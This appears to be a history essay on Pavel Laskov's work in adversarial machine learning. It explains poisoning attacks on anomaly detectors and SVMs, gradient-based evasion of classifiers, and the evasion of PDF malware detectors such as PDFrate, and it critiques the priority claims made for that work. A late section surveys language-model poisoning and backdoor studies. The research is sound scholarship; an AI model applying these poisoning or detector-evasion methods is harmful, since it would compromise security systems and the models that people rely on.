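# Pavel Laskov's influence on adversarial machine learning and the question of who came first

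## Laskov's work and attacks on learning systems before 2012

Pavel Laskov is a computer scientist who applies machine learning to computer security. He holds the Hilti Chair of Data and Application Security at the University of Liechtenstein. He co-wrote several early papers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The best known are a 2012 paper on attacking the training data of a widely used learning algorithm and a 2013 paper on getting malicious inputs past a trained model. When the 2012 paper won an award ten years later, the University of Liechtenstein called the 2013 attack the first that could bypass a trained model, and added that researchers from Google, New York University and Montreal independently discovered the same phenomenon in 2014.

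Laskov received his doctorate from the University of Delaware in 2001, according to the University of Liechtenstein's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Pavel Laskov*. He led research groups at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin until 2009, was a Heisenberg Fellow at the University of Tübingen from 2009 to 2014, headed a threat-analysis team at Huawei in Munich, and moved to Liechtenstein in 2018. He worked on the theory of attacks with Marius Kloft, who was then at Berkeley and the Technical University of Berlin. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari and Blaine Nelson, who had been in Berkeley's group on secure learning, joined him in Tübingen in 2011, and that October the three published a workshop paper, *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*. Nedim Šrndić, also at Tübingen, worked with him on detecting malicious PDF files.

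"Who came first" can mean who published a result earliest or whose work later researchers built on. The two can differ, because the earliest paper of its kind may have no effect on a neighbouring field whose members never read it. Dates establish the order of publication, provided one is exact about what each paper did. Showing that a paper was the source of later work requires citations, a borrowed method or some contact between the people.

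### The terms, with a small spam filter

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. Take a spam filter that counts two words in an email, "prize" ($x_1$) and "meeting" ($x_2$), and computes a score:

$$g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1$$

This score is the filter's discriminant function. If it is positive, the email goes to the spam folder. A message with "prize" twice and no "meeting" scores 3, so the filter classifies it as spam. During training, the program fits the numbers 2, −1 and −1 to emails that people have already labelled.

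The gradient of $g$ is the list of its rates of change, one for each feature, here $(2, -1)$. A spammer can use it to choose his edits. Each "prize" removed lowers the score by 2 and each "meeting" added lowers it by 1, so adding four "meetings" brings the message down to −1 and into the inbox. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input and leaves the trained filter unchanged. Many researchers now call such an altered input an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy and colleagues introduced for images with barely visible changes. In a poisoning attack, the spammer corrupts the training data instead. He sends junk mail full of the word "meeting" and the recipients report it. When the filter is next trained, it learns to treat "meeting" as a sign of spam and begins to block honest invitations.

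Many straight lines could separate the two kinds of email. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the line with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap to the nearest emails on either side. Only some of the training emails, the support vectors, determine where that line runs. Remove any other email, retrain, and the line stays put. Where no straight line will do, the SVM can use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score becomes

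$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b$$

where $x_i$ is a training email, $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, $\alpha_i$ is a weight that is zero for everything except the support vectors, and $b$ is a constant. The common RBF kernel, $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2)$, is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. An email therefore scores high if it lies near spam that the SVM has kept as support vectors, and the boundary between the classes can curve.

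In the linear filter, the gradient is the same everywhere, so an attacker can use one list of good words for every message. With an RBF kernel, the gradient varies from point to point, so a word that helps one message evade the filter may make another easier to detect.

### Attacks from 2004 to 2010

Evasion of trained models was well known long before 2013. *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of the field by two of its participants, Biggio and Roli, begins with work by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in 2005. Both groups studied linear spam filters and showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message through while keeping the message readable. To change as few words as possible, the attacker started with those to which the filter gave the largest weights, either disguising bad words or adding good ones. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed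 defending the filter by retraining it repeatedly on simulated attacks.

So the university's statement about the 2013 attack is wrong as it stands. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Laskov, made a more careful claim in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), where they wrote that earlier work had dealt with evasion only for "linear and convex-inducing classifiers". (A convex-inducing classifier gives at least one of its two classes a region without dents or holes.) Their attack could still be the first on classifiers with boundaries of more general shape, and this narrower claim deserves checking.

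*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, gave the subject a common vocabulary. It classified attacks, suggested defences and derived a lower bound, for one simple model, on the work an attacker must do. Its taxonomy separates causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a finished model. It also separates attacks on integrity, which let something bad through, from attacks on availability, which make the system reject what it should accept. The "meeting" campaign above is a causative attack on availability, while the spammer who pads his own message carries out an exploratory attack on integrity.

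Learning theorists had studied poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, since the late 1980s, but Kloft and Laskov noted in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) that these results had no connection to the algorithms then in use. Practical attacks appeared from 2006 on. Biggio and Roli list one by James Newsome and colleagues, who misled a system that generates malware signatures. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter much as in the example above. They put words common in legitimate mail into spam that the filter would train on, and it began to reject legitimate mail. In 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. They injected chaff, which is traffic sent only to distort what the detector learned as normal.

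In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov described earlier studies of poisoning as confined to "simple anomaly detection methods". That is not quite accurate, because Nelson himself had led the 2008 work that poisoned a spam filter, which is a classifier and not an anomaly detector. The 2012 paper was therefore not the first to poison a classifier, and anything new in it must lie in the kind of algorithm it attacked and the way it computed the attack.

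### Laskov and Kloft: attack as optimisation

Laskov's own contribution before 2011 was mostly a method meant to measure how secure a learning algorithm is, somewhat as cryptographers do for ciphers. Laskov and Kloft described it in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (2009). The analyst first formally describes the learner and the attacker, including the attacker's knowledge and goal, and then specifies the attacker's constraints, such as the share of the training data he controls. Finally, the analyst works out the best possible attack under those constraints and proves a limit on what it can gain.

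The attacker's aim thus becomes a quantity to maximise or minimise. In the spam example, "get the message through" becomes "make $g(x)$ as small as possible with at most five changed words", which an optimisation procedure can try to solve. Biggio, Corona and colleagues credit Laskov and Kloft with this suggestion in the 2013 paper. This documents a link between the earlier work and the later one, but Laskov is an author of both, so it is only weak evidence of his influence on anyone outside the group.

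*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives a full analysis of an attack on a very simple anomaly detector. The detector stores the centre $c$ of the traffic it has seen and raises an alarm for any request farther than a radius $r$ from it. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector keeps updating the centre with the requests it accepts. The attacker has an exploit outside the radius. He cannot alter stored data, but he can send new requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the detector and its current state exactly, which he can come close to in practice by eavesdropping on the same traffic. They proved that his best move is to place each poisoned request on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. Each time the detector accepts one, the centre shifts a little, and he repeats this until the exploit counts as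 normal.

How long this takes depends on the detector's memory. Let $n$ be the number of training points at the start, $i$ the number of poisoned points, and $D_i$ the distance the centre has moved towards the exploit, in radii. If the detector remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Nelson and Anthony Joseph had found in 2006 that, for a detector that keeps all its past data, the number of poisoned points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move. This was reassuring, but such a detector adapts badly to new traffic, so Kloft and Laskov studied one with a fixed window of $n$ points. In the simplest version every poisoned point moves the centre by the same amount, and after $i$ points it has moved $D_i = i/n$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 points,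 against at least 19,000 for the detector with unlimited memory. Kloft and Laskov also tried a version that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which looks harder to shift. In simulations the attack still progressed linearly, and it was faster when the data had more dimensions.

The picture changes if the attacker controls only a fraction $\nu$ of the incoming traffic. The poisoned points push the centre outwards while the ordinary ones pull it back, and the pull grows with the distance. The two balance at an expected displacement of

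$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. If the exploit lies farther out than that, the attack should fail.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal web requests from a server at Laskov's former institute and on 69 attack instances of 20 kinds. For one exploit against a Microsoft web server, they calculated that the attacker would need to supply 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across all 20 kinds, the attacker needed roughly 5% to 15%.

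The agreement is impressive, but the same data somewhat weaken the contrast between short and long memory. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, and over such short distances the logarithm is nearly a straight line. To cover 0.18 radii with $n = 1{,}000$, the formulas give 180 poisoned points for the short-memory detector and about 197 for the other. Keeping all past data would therefore have added very little protection against these exploits. The server's protection came from the cap on the attacker's share of the traffic. The cap result also assumes that the detector accepts all normal requests, which Kloft and Laskov called somewhat unrealistic and dropped in the longer version of the analysis, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2012.

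Kloft and Laskov acknowledged their debt to Nelson and Joseph's paper, whose theorem they re-proved and extended. They overstated the case when they called it "the only previous work pertaining to the security of anomaly detection". Rubinstein and colleagues had poisoned a network anomaly detector the year before, and Kloft and Laskov's own introduction cites a 2006 paper by Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee on evading such detectors. The exact analysis of a detector with limited memory appears to be original to Kloft and Laskov.

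### Workshops and a journal issue

Laskov also helped to bring the field together. In 2007 he and Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its stated aims were to look for problems shared by different security applications and to get security and machine-learning researchers talking to each other. In January 2008 Laskov posted a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on the same theme, which he and Lippmann would guest-edit. One of its questions was how much effort an adversary needs to reach a given goal, which he and Kloft set out to calculate a year later. The issue came out in 2010 and included *The Security of Machine Learning* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, which extended the Berkeley group's taxonomy and became a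 standard reference.

In September 2012 Laskov was one of four organisers of a week-long meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. The others were Joseph and Doug Tygar from Berkeley and Fabio Roli from Cagliari, with Nelson as coordinator. (Biggio and Roli date the meeting to 2013, the year its proceedings appeared.) According to Schloss Dagstuhl's page for *Security of Machine Learning* (2022), he organised another meeting there ten years later with Biggio, Nicholas Carlini of Google and Konrad Rieck of TU Braunschweig. In their report on that seminar, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues date powerful attacks on mainstream learning algorithms to the early 2010s. This dating favours two of the four organisers, but it is defensible if "mainstream" excludes linear spam filters.

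The participants listed on Schloss Dagstuhl's page for the workshop *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) include Biggio, Šrndić, Lowd and Rubinstein. The list shows that these researchers were in contact, so later work within this circle can hardly count as independent of earlier work, though organising the workshop gives nobody a claim to an invention. None of the seven researchers who published the 2014 paper on deep networks is on the list.

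## The 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines

By 2010, researchers had poisoned only simple learners. In Tübingen in 2011, Laskov, Biggio and Nelson wondered whether manipulated data could also defeat the more complex algorithms in mainstream use, according to the University of Liechtenstein. They chose the SVM, which was popular and had a well-developed theory. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, appeared in 2012 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It gives a procedure for computing a single training example that badly damages the trained classifier.

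### The attacker's problem

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the victim's training data, and can draw new data from the same source. They call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but argue that a real attacker could collect a similar data set and use that instead, and that full knowledge shows the worst case. The attacker adds one point $x_c$ to the training data. Its label $y_c$ is fixed in advance, so the attacker chooses only where to put the point.

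To measure the damage, he keeps a validation set of $m$ honest examples. The hinge loss of an example is $\max(0, 1 - y\,g(x))$. It is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x_c} \; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k\, g_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

where $g_{x_c}$ is the score function that the SVM learns when $x_c$ is among its training data. Counting errors would match his aim more closely, but the count changes in jumps and gives him no slope to follow.

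The point $x_c$ affects the loss only through training. If it moves, retraining gives the SVM new weights and a new constant $b$, and every score changes. The attacker could nudge the point in each direction and retrain to measure the change in loss, but a 784-pixel image would require 784 retrainings for every step.

### Predicting the retrained classifier

The attacker can predict the retrained classifier without running the training, because a trained SVM satisfies exact conditions. The SVM tolerates some training points on the wrong side of the margin, and a constant $C$ caps the weight $\alpha_i$ of each point. After training, a point with $y_i g(x_i) > 1$ has weight zero and so no influence. A point with $y_i g(x_i) = 1$ lies on the edge of the margin and has a weight between 0 and $C$. A point with $y_i g(x_i) < 1$ is inside the margin or misclassified, and has the full weight $C$.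 The weights in each class also add up to the same total, so $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$.

Suppose $x_c$ moves by a tiny amount and no point changes group. The edge points must still be on the edge after retraining. This gives one linear equation for each edge point, plus one for the balance of weights. The unknowns are the changes in the edge points' weights and the change in $b$, so there are exactly as many unknowns as equations. The solution is

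$$\begin{pmatrix} db \\ d\alpha_S \end{pmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{pmatrix} 0 & y_S^\top \\ y_S & Q_{SS} \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ dQ_{Sc} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $S$ is the set of edge points, $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j)$ is the similarity between points $i$ and $j$ multiplied by their labels, and $dQ_{Sc}$ is the change in the edge points' similarity to the poisoned point, also multiplied by the labels, as the poisoned point moves. From $db$ and $d\alpha_S$, the attacker can compute how every validation score changes, and so the gradient of $L$.

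A small case can be checked by hand. Take two features, rescaled so that they can be negative, and let $C = 1$. The training data are a legitimate email at $(-1, 0)$ and two spam emails at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. The attacker copies the spam at $(1, 0)$, labels the copy legitimate and adds it. The SVM then learns $g(x) = x_1$. Its edge points are the legitimate email and the real spam at $(1, 0)$, each with weight 0.75. If the attacker moves his copy sideways to $(1.2, 0)$, the two weights rise to 0.85 and $g$ stays exactly as it was, so he has gained nothing. If he moves it up to $(1, q)$, the SVM learns

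$$g(x) = x_1 - q\,x_2$$

and the boundary tilts. An honest spam email at $(1, 2)$, which used to score 1, now scores $1 - 2q$. Its hinge loss grows by 0.2 for every 0.1 that the copy moves up, and once $q$ passes 0.5 the filter lets it through. The gradient tells the attacker to go up and not sideways. When $q$ reaches about 1.41, the copy itself arrives at the edge of the margin and changes group, and from there on the equations are different.

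This is why the algorithm takes small steps. It copies a point from the class under attack and flips the label. It then retrains the SVM with the point included, computes the gradient, moves the point a short fixed distance along it, and repeats until the loss barely grows. The loss can have many peaks, so the procedure finds a good local maximum, which is not necessarily the best point. It can also stall at the start if the copied point is too close to the region of its new label, because the point's weight may fall to zero, and moving it then has no effect.

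The method also works with kernels, because the position of $x_c$ enters the gradient only through the similarities $k(x_i, x_c)$. For the RBF kernel the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial k(x_i, x_c)}{\partial x_c} = 2\gamma\, k(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c)$$

An SVM with a nonlinear kernel in effect transforms the data into another space, where its curved boundary becomes flat. With such a kernel, earlier attack methods, including Kloft and Laskov's from 2010, could place attack points only in that transformed space. An attacker can't insert points there directly; he has to submit an actual email or image, and there may be none that corresponds to the point he wants. The 2012 method instead modifies the input itself.

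### Where the derivation came from

The idea of following an SVM's solution while its conditions continue to hold comes from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's 2001 paper, *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. They wanted to add a training point without starting again. Their algorithm raises the new point's weight from zero and adjusts the other weights so that all earlier points keep satisfying the conditions. It also runs in reverse, so testing how the classifier would do without a given example takes little computation. The 2012 paper cites them for the principle and uses their algorithm to retrain after each step. It adds a way to vary a point's *position* rather than its weight, which requires inverting the same matrix.

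Laskov knew this algorithm unusually well. In *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (2006), Laskov, Gehl and colleagues rederived it, analysed its convergence and reorganised its computations so that it ran 5 to 20 times faster. They also noted that hardly anyone had taken it up and that they knew of no successful practical application. The 2006 article contains the formulas for how the solution responds to a new point and the matrix identity that the 2012 paper uses to invert its system, but the 2012 paper does not cite it. The central derivation may have been Laskov's, but the 2012 paper does not identify each author's contribution, and its first author, Biggio, had come to Tübingen to work on poisoning.

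### The test on handwritten digits

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov first tried the attack on artificial data, two clouds of 25 training points each in the plane. In two dimensions, they could compute the damage an attack point would do at every position and compare that with the attack's result. With a linear kernel the loss has no upper limit, so they confined the point to a box, and the attack moved it to a corner. With the RBF kernel, the attack stopped at a position that also gave the highest classification error in the area.

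The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and three pairs of digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each SVM had a linear kernel and 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs shown, a single added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The added image began as a copy of an existing one with its label flipped. The 2–5% already includes the harm done by that copy, so the rise comes entirely from the changes the attack then made to the image. The attack visibly straightened the bottom of the 7 until it resembled a 1, and made the 9 rounder, like an 8.

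This is a large effect for about 1% of the training data, but the conditions favoured the attacker. A hundred images only loosely constrain an SVM with 784 features, and a single point should matter much less among thousands. The paper has no test of that size. The figures also come from example runs. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov averaged over many random training sets and added more points, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned data, but it varied a lot from run to run. They tested the kernel version, the more original part of the work, only on the artificial data.

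The attacker must control the label, which is the limit that "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" stresses most. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam, and the attack requires a particular label. The attacker must also turn the computed point back into a real object. This is easy with images because the features are the pixels, but there may be no sensible email with a given list of feature values. The paper also places multiple points one after another, and leaves open how to optimise them together and which points to start from.

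In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Nelson and six others restated the attack and explained that it threatens classifiers that retrain on data collected during use, especially when people label little or none of that data. This partly answers the objection about labels, since an attacker may find it easier to mislead an automatic labeller than a person.

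### What was new

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* overstates its novelty. Its conclusion calls the attack "the first step toward the security analysis of SVM against training data attacks". But in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already shown that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and had proposed a correction to the kernel matrix as a defence. Their earlier attack flipped the labels of existing points chosen by rules of thumb. The 2012 paper does not cite the 2011 paper.

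The other is the remark about simple anomaly detectors, which overlooks the 2008 attack on a spam filter. The 2012 paper cites that attack only as an example of an attacker who uses substitute training data, and it deserved more. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a widely used filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They also stated the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem of finding the email that, once the filter has trained on it, most increases the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. Because that filter scores each word independently, the solution is to include every word the victim might receive. Their attack was also more realistic in one respect, since it needed only the label "spam", which a recipient would give such a message anyway.

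The same shortcut does not work for an SVM, because a new point can change the weights of many others at once. In 2012 the three authors showed how to calculate this combined response for a widely used learning algorithm and use it for gradient ascent, working in the space of actual inputs even when the kernel is nonlinear. Judging by the earlier papers, they were the first to do this.

Later accounts mostly give them about this much credit. Biggio and Roli say that the poisoning attacks of 2006–2010 "paved the way" for attacks on more complex learners. They cite three papers for those later attacks, and the SVM paper is the earliest. Biggio could have claimed more in a history of his own field, so this account is easier to trust.

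The SVM paper received ICML's 2022 Test of Time Award, which honours a paper from the conference ten years earlier. Two other 2012 papers received honourable mentions, including a well-known Google paper on learning visual features from unlabelled images (ICML, *Test of Time Award*, 2022). The committee called the SVM paper "one of the earliest and most impactful papers" on poisoning and credited it with starting thorough investigation of the problem (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). "One of the earliest" is accurate, but the award is better evidence that the paper was influential than that it came first.

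### From SVMs to neural networks and language models

Later papers describe the attacker's task as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. In the inner problem, the victim trains a model by minimising loss on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned data so that the trained model does badly on honest examples. The 2012 attack fits this description, and it replaced the inner problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Biggio and Roli call this a common trick and cite later attacks that used it on other learners, such as ridge regression.

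The method does not carry over well to neural networks. The system of equations for an SVM has one unknown per edge point plus one, whereas a network may have millions of parameters, and the corresponding calculation requires heavy computation and becomes unstable. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, kept the bilevel problem but solved it differently. They differentiate through the training run, tracing the parameter updates backwards from the end. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm reconstructs the states as it goes. The paper cites the SVM attack among those its formulation covers, so the influence is direct, although the two papers share an author in Biggio and Laskov did not co-write the later one. Biggio and Roli still described attempts to poison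 deep networks as preliminary.

The computation required for that derivative is still an obstacle. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment responds to actions, sets up a bilevel problem of the same form and identifies the derivative of the trained solution as the main difficulty.

Research on poisoning language models mostly studies the same problem as the 2012 paper but does not use its method. Much of it measures how much poison an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poison in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is gibberish,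 or English documents followed by a French translation, and can be made without computing gradients. Crude poison had also worked outside the laboratory. Biggio and Roli cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive remarks.

Some attacks on language models compute their poison with gradients. *Winter Soldier* (2025) aims to teach a model a secret sequence without including it in the training text, by searching for other text that would push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction. Words cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, so the search works with probabilities over words. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) also compares each candidate example's gradient with a target direction, but for fine-tuning, a later training stage. Both attacks use gradients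 to shape training data, as the 2012 attack did, but they match update directions instead of solving for how a fully trained model will respond.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026), on selecting sets of poisoned examples that plant hidden behaviour in language models, cites the SVM paper. Its subject is close to the question of which set of points an attacker should start from, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had left for future work.

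## The 2013 evasion attack and the PDF malware detectors

While Laskov was working on poisoning, he and Šrndić were also building detectors for malicious PDF files. One looked so hard to fool that it prompted a new attack on trained classifiers. Laskov is an author of all three papers on this work, which appeared between February 2013 and May 2014.

### A detector that seemed hard to fool

A PDF file is roughly a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, forms and sometimes scripts. Malware authors are good at hiding scripts, so Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, looked at the shape of the tree instead of the scripts. Their program records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree a file contains. Malicious files often lack metadata, for example, and often have a path to an action that runs when the file opens. An SVM with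 an RBF kernel, trained on these features, missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on 90,834 harmless ones.

Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knows the trained model but can only add content, because removing content might break the exploit. A decision tree, which classifies a file by a series of yes-or-no tests, was trivial to evade. They found a test that could lead to a "benign" verdict and added the one feature it looked for. Evading a linear SVM took moderate effort and involved adding the features weighted most strongly toward "benign". The same approach failed against the RBF SVM.

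Šrndić and Laskov then tried mimicry, copying all the features of the harmless file that the RBF SVM most confidently classified as benign into each of 5,000 malicious examples. The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. The same attack cut a linear SVM's detection rate to about 50%. They give the success rate against the RBF SVM as 0.025%, though two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. They had no rigorous explanation for this robustness, but guessed that the kernel's nonlinear transformation is hard to invert, so an attacker who controls the file's features has little control over what the classifier uses. They also suggested that classifiers that are easy to interpret may be easy to evade.

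The experiment is too weak to support this. It used one harmless file as camouflage for all 5,000 malicious ones, and it never used the SVM's score to decide what to add to a particular file. In one week of a ten-week trial on newly collected files, the detector had also missed 37% of the malicious files, mostly because 1,842 of them had exactly the same structure, which fell just on the benign side of the boundary. Nobody appears to have designed those files to beat this detector.

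### Following the gradient

Later in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio, Nelson and four others from Cagliari in a paper on how to attack nonlinear classifiers directly. The attacker starts with a malicious input $x^0$ and looks for the input with the lowest score within a budget of change:

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the input, for instance the number of keywords added to a file. A negative score is enough to evade the classifier, but Biggio and colleagues argue that a defender could adjust the threshold slightly to stop an input that barely crosses the boundary. Their attacker therefore changes the input as much as the limit on $d$ allows, to make the misclassification as confident as possible.

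The method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of $g$ at the current input and takes a short step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. If the step takes him over budget, he moves back to the edge of the allowed region (the projection). He repeats this until the score barely changes. For an RBF SVM the downhill direction is

$$-\nabla g(x) = 2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i)\,(x - x_i)$$

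Each malicious support vector pushes the input away and each benign one pulls it closer, with the nearest ones having the most effect. The attacker needs only the gradient, which is easy to calculate, and doesn't have to invert the kernel's transformation. The 2012 poisoning attack had already used the same derivative of the kernel.

Descent can still go wrong, as a case with one feature shows. Rescale the feature so that the only benign training file is at 0 and two malicious ones are at −4 and 4. With $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 2$, the trained SVM is very nearly

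$$g(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}\bigl[k(x,-4) + k(x,4)\bigr] - \tfrac{4}{3}\,k(x,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The attacker has a malicious file at 5, with a score of 0.58. He moves right, away from the malicious training file at 4, because that lowers the score. But far from all the training data, every similarity is close to zero and the score levels off at 1/3, so the SVM will still classify his file as malicious however far he goes. The benign region lies to the left, on the other side of the hump in the score at 4.

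Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term, which they call mimicry, to reward the attacker for approaching known benign examples. In its RBF form, the new objective is

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{benign}} e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / h}$$

where $n$ is the number of benign examples, $h$ sets how far their pull extends and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the example, with $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 10$, the pull of the benign file outweighs the slope. The attacker's file moves left over the hump and crosses the boundary near 1.2, so he needs a budget of about 3.8. Where plain descent already works, the extra term usually makes the attack slower and costs more changes.

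All this assumes that the attacker can compute $g$. If he can't, he collects similar data, trains a surrogate classifier on it and attacks that instead. Ideally he labels the data by querying the target, so that the surrogate reproduces the target's mistakes too. He still has to know which features the target uses and, in this paper, what kind of classifier it is.

Besides Laskov and Kloft's 2009 framework, Biggio and colleagues acknowledge Polina Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2002), which inspired the gradient method. To understand what a kernel classifier had learned about the difference between two groups, Golland worked out the direction that would move any given input towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. Such directions had therefore been used on nonlinear classifiers for more than ten years when the 2013 paper turned the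 idea into an attack, with a limit on the size of the change, constraints on which changes are feasible, and a way to proceed without knowing the model.

### The tests on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on what they call a toy example, altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM trained on 100 images classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning almost 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the SVM reliably classified the final image as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Because the SVM was linear, the example illustrates the method but provides no evidence about nonlinear classifiers.

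That evidence comes from the PDF experiments, which used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detector classified files by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared, a representation that Davide Maiorca and colleagues at Cagliari had published in 2012. It was therefore a different detector from the one that had resisted mimicry in February. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and the experiments varied the limit from 0 to 50 additions. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files got past it.

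An attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM with 5 to 10 keyword additions, usually by adding the same keyword repeatedly. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but it also failed as the number of allowed additions grew. With some settings, mimicry made the attack on the RBF SVM much more successful.

The neural networks, each with a single hidden layer, resisted plain descent best. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions in the score. The network's output is $g = 1/(1 + e^{-h(x)})$, where $h(x)$ is now a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant, and its gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$. For a file that the network rates 99.9% likely to be malicious, this factor is about 0.001, so a step barely changes the score and the procedure stops. Mimicry allowed the attack to continue. Minimising $h$ itself would also have helped, because $h$ rises and falls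 with $g$ but its gradient lacks this factor. At least part of the networks' apparent robustness therefore came from a weakness in the attack, much as with the SVM in February.

An attacker using plain gradient descent did almost as well with a surrogate trained on only 100 files as with full knowledge of the target classifier. The result was important, but the test conditions made the attack easier, because the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on files from the same collection.

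The experiments also produced no PDF files. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) point out in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* that the 2013 attack changed only the lists of feature values. The restriction to additions was meant to ensure that a real file could match the altered list, but nobody had built one and checked that its exploit still ran. Also in 2013, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto evaded several PDF detectors with real files in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*. They used no gradient, and they hid malicious content inside a harmless file rather than disguising a malicious one.

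### An attack on a working detector

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (May 2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that researchers at George Mason University had built to detect malicious PDFs. PDFrate used a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and reported the share of trees that classified a file as malicious. It had 202 features, mostly metadata and simple counts. Its developers had publicly described 135 of them, and Šrndić and Laskov found a way to change 68.

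They compared four levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker always knew the features he could read and change. He might also know the training data, the type of classifier, or both. In every case he worked offline and submitted only the finished files. He used two attacks. In the first, he made a malicious file imitate 30 different harmless files in turn and kept the version that did best against his own local model. The second was the 2013 gradient attack. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. He therefore ran this attack on a surrogate SVM with an RBF kernel.

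Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training set, which ought to have been especially hard to disguise. All but three had a score of 100%. They turned the results of the attacks into real PDFs and confirmed with a separate analysis service that these were still malicious. These were the median scores afterwards:

| What the attacker knew | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
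|---|---|---|
| Some features only | Mimicry | about 42% |
| Some features only | Gradient attack on a surrogate SVM | about 33% |
| Features, training data and classifier type | Mimicry | about 28% |

PDFrate did not set a threshold for calling a file malicious. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as benign in every attack except the mimicry attack in which the attacker knew only the features.

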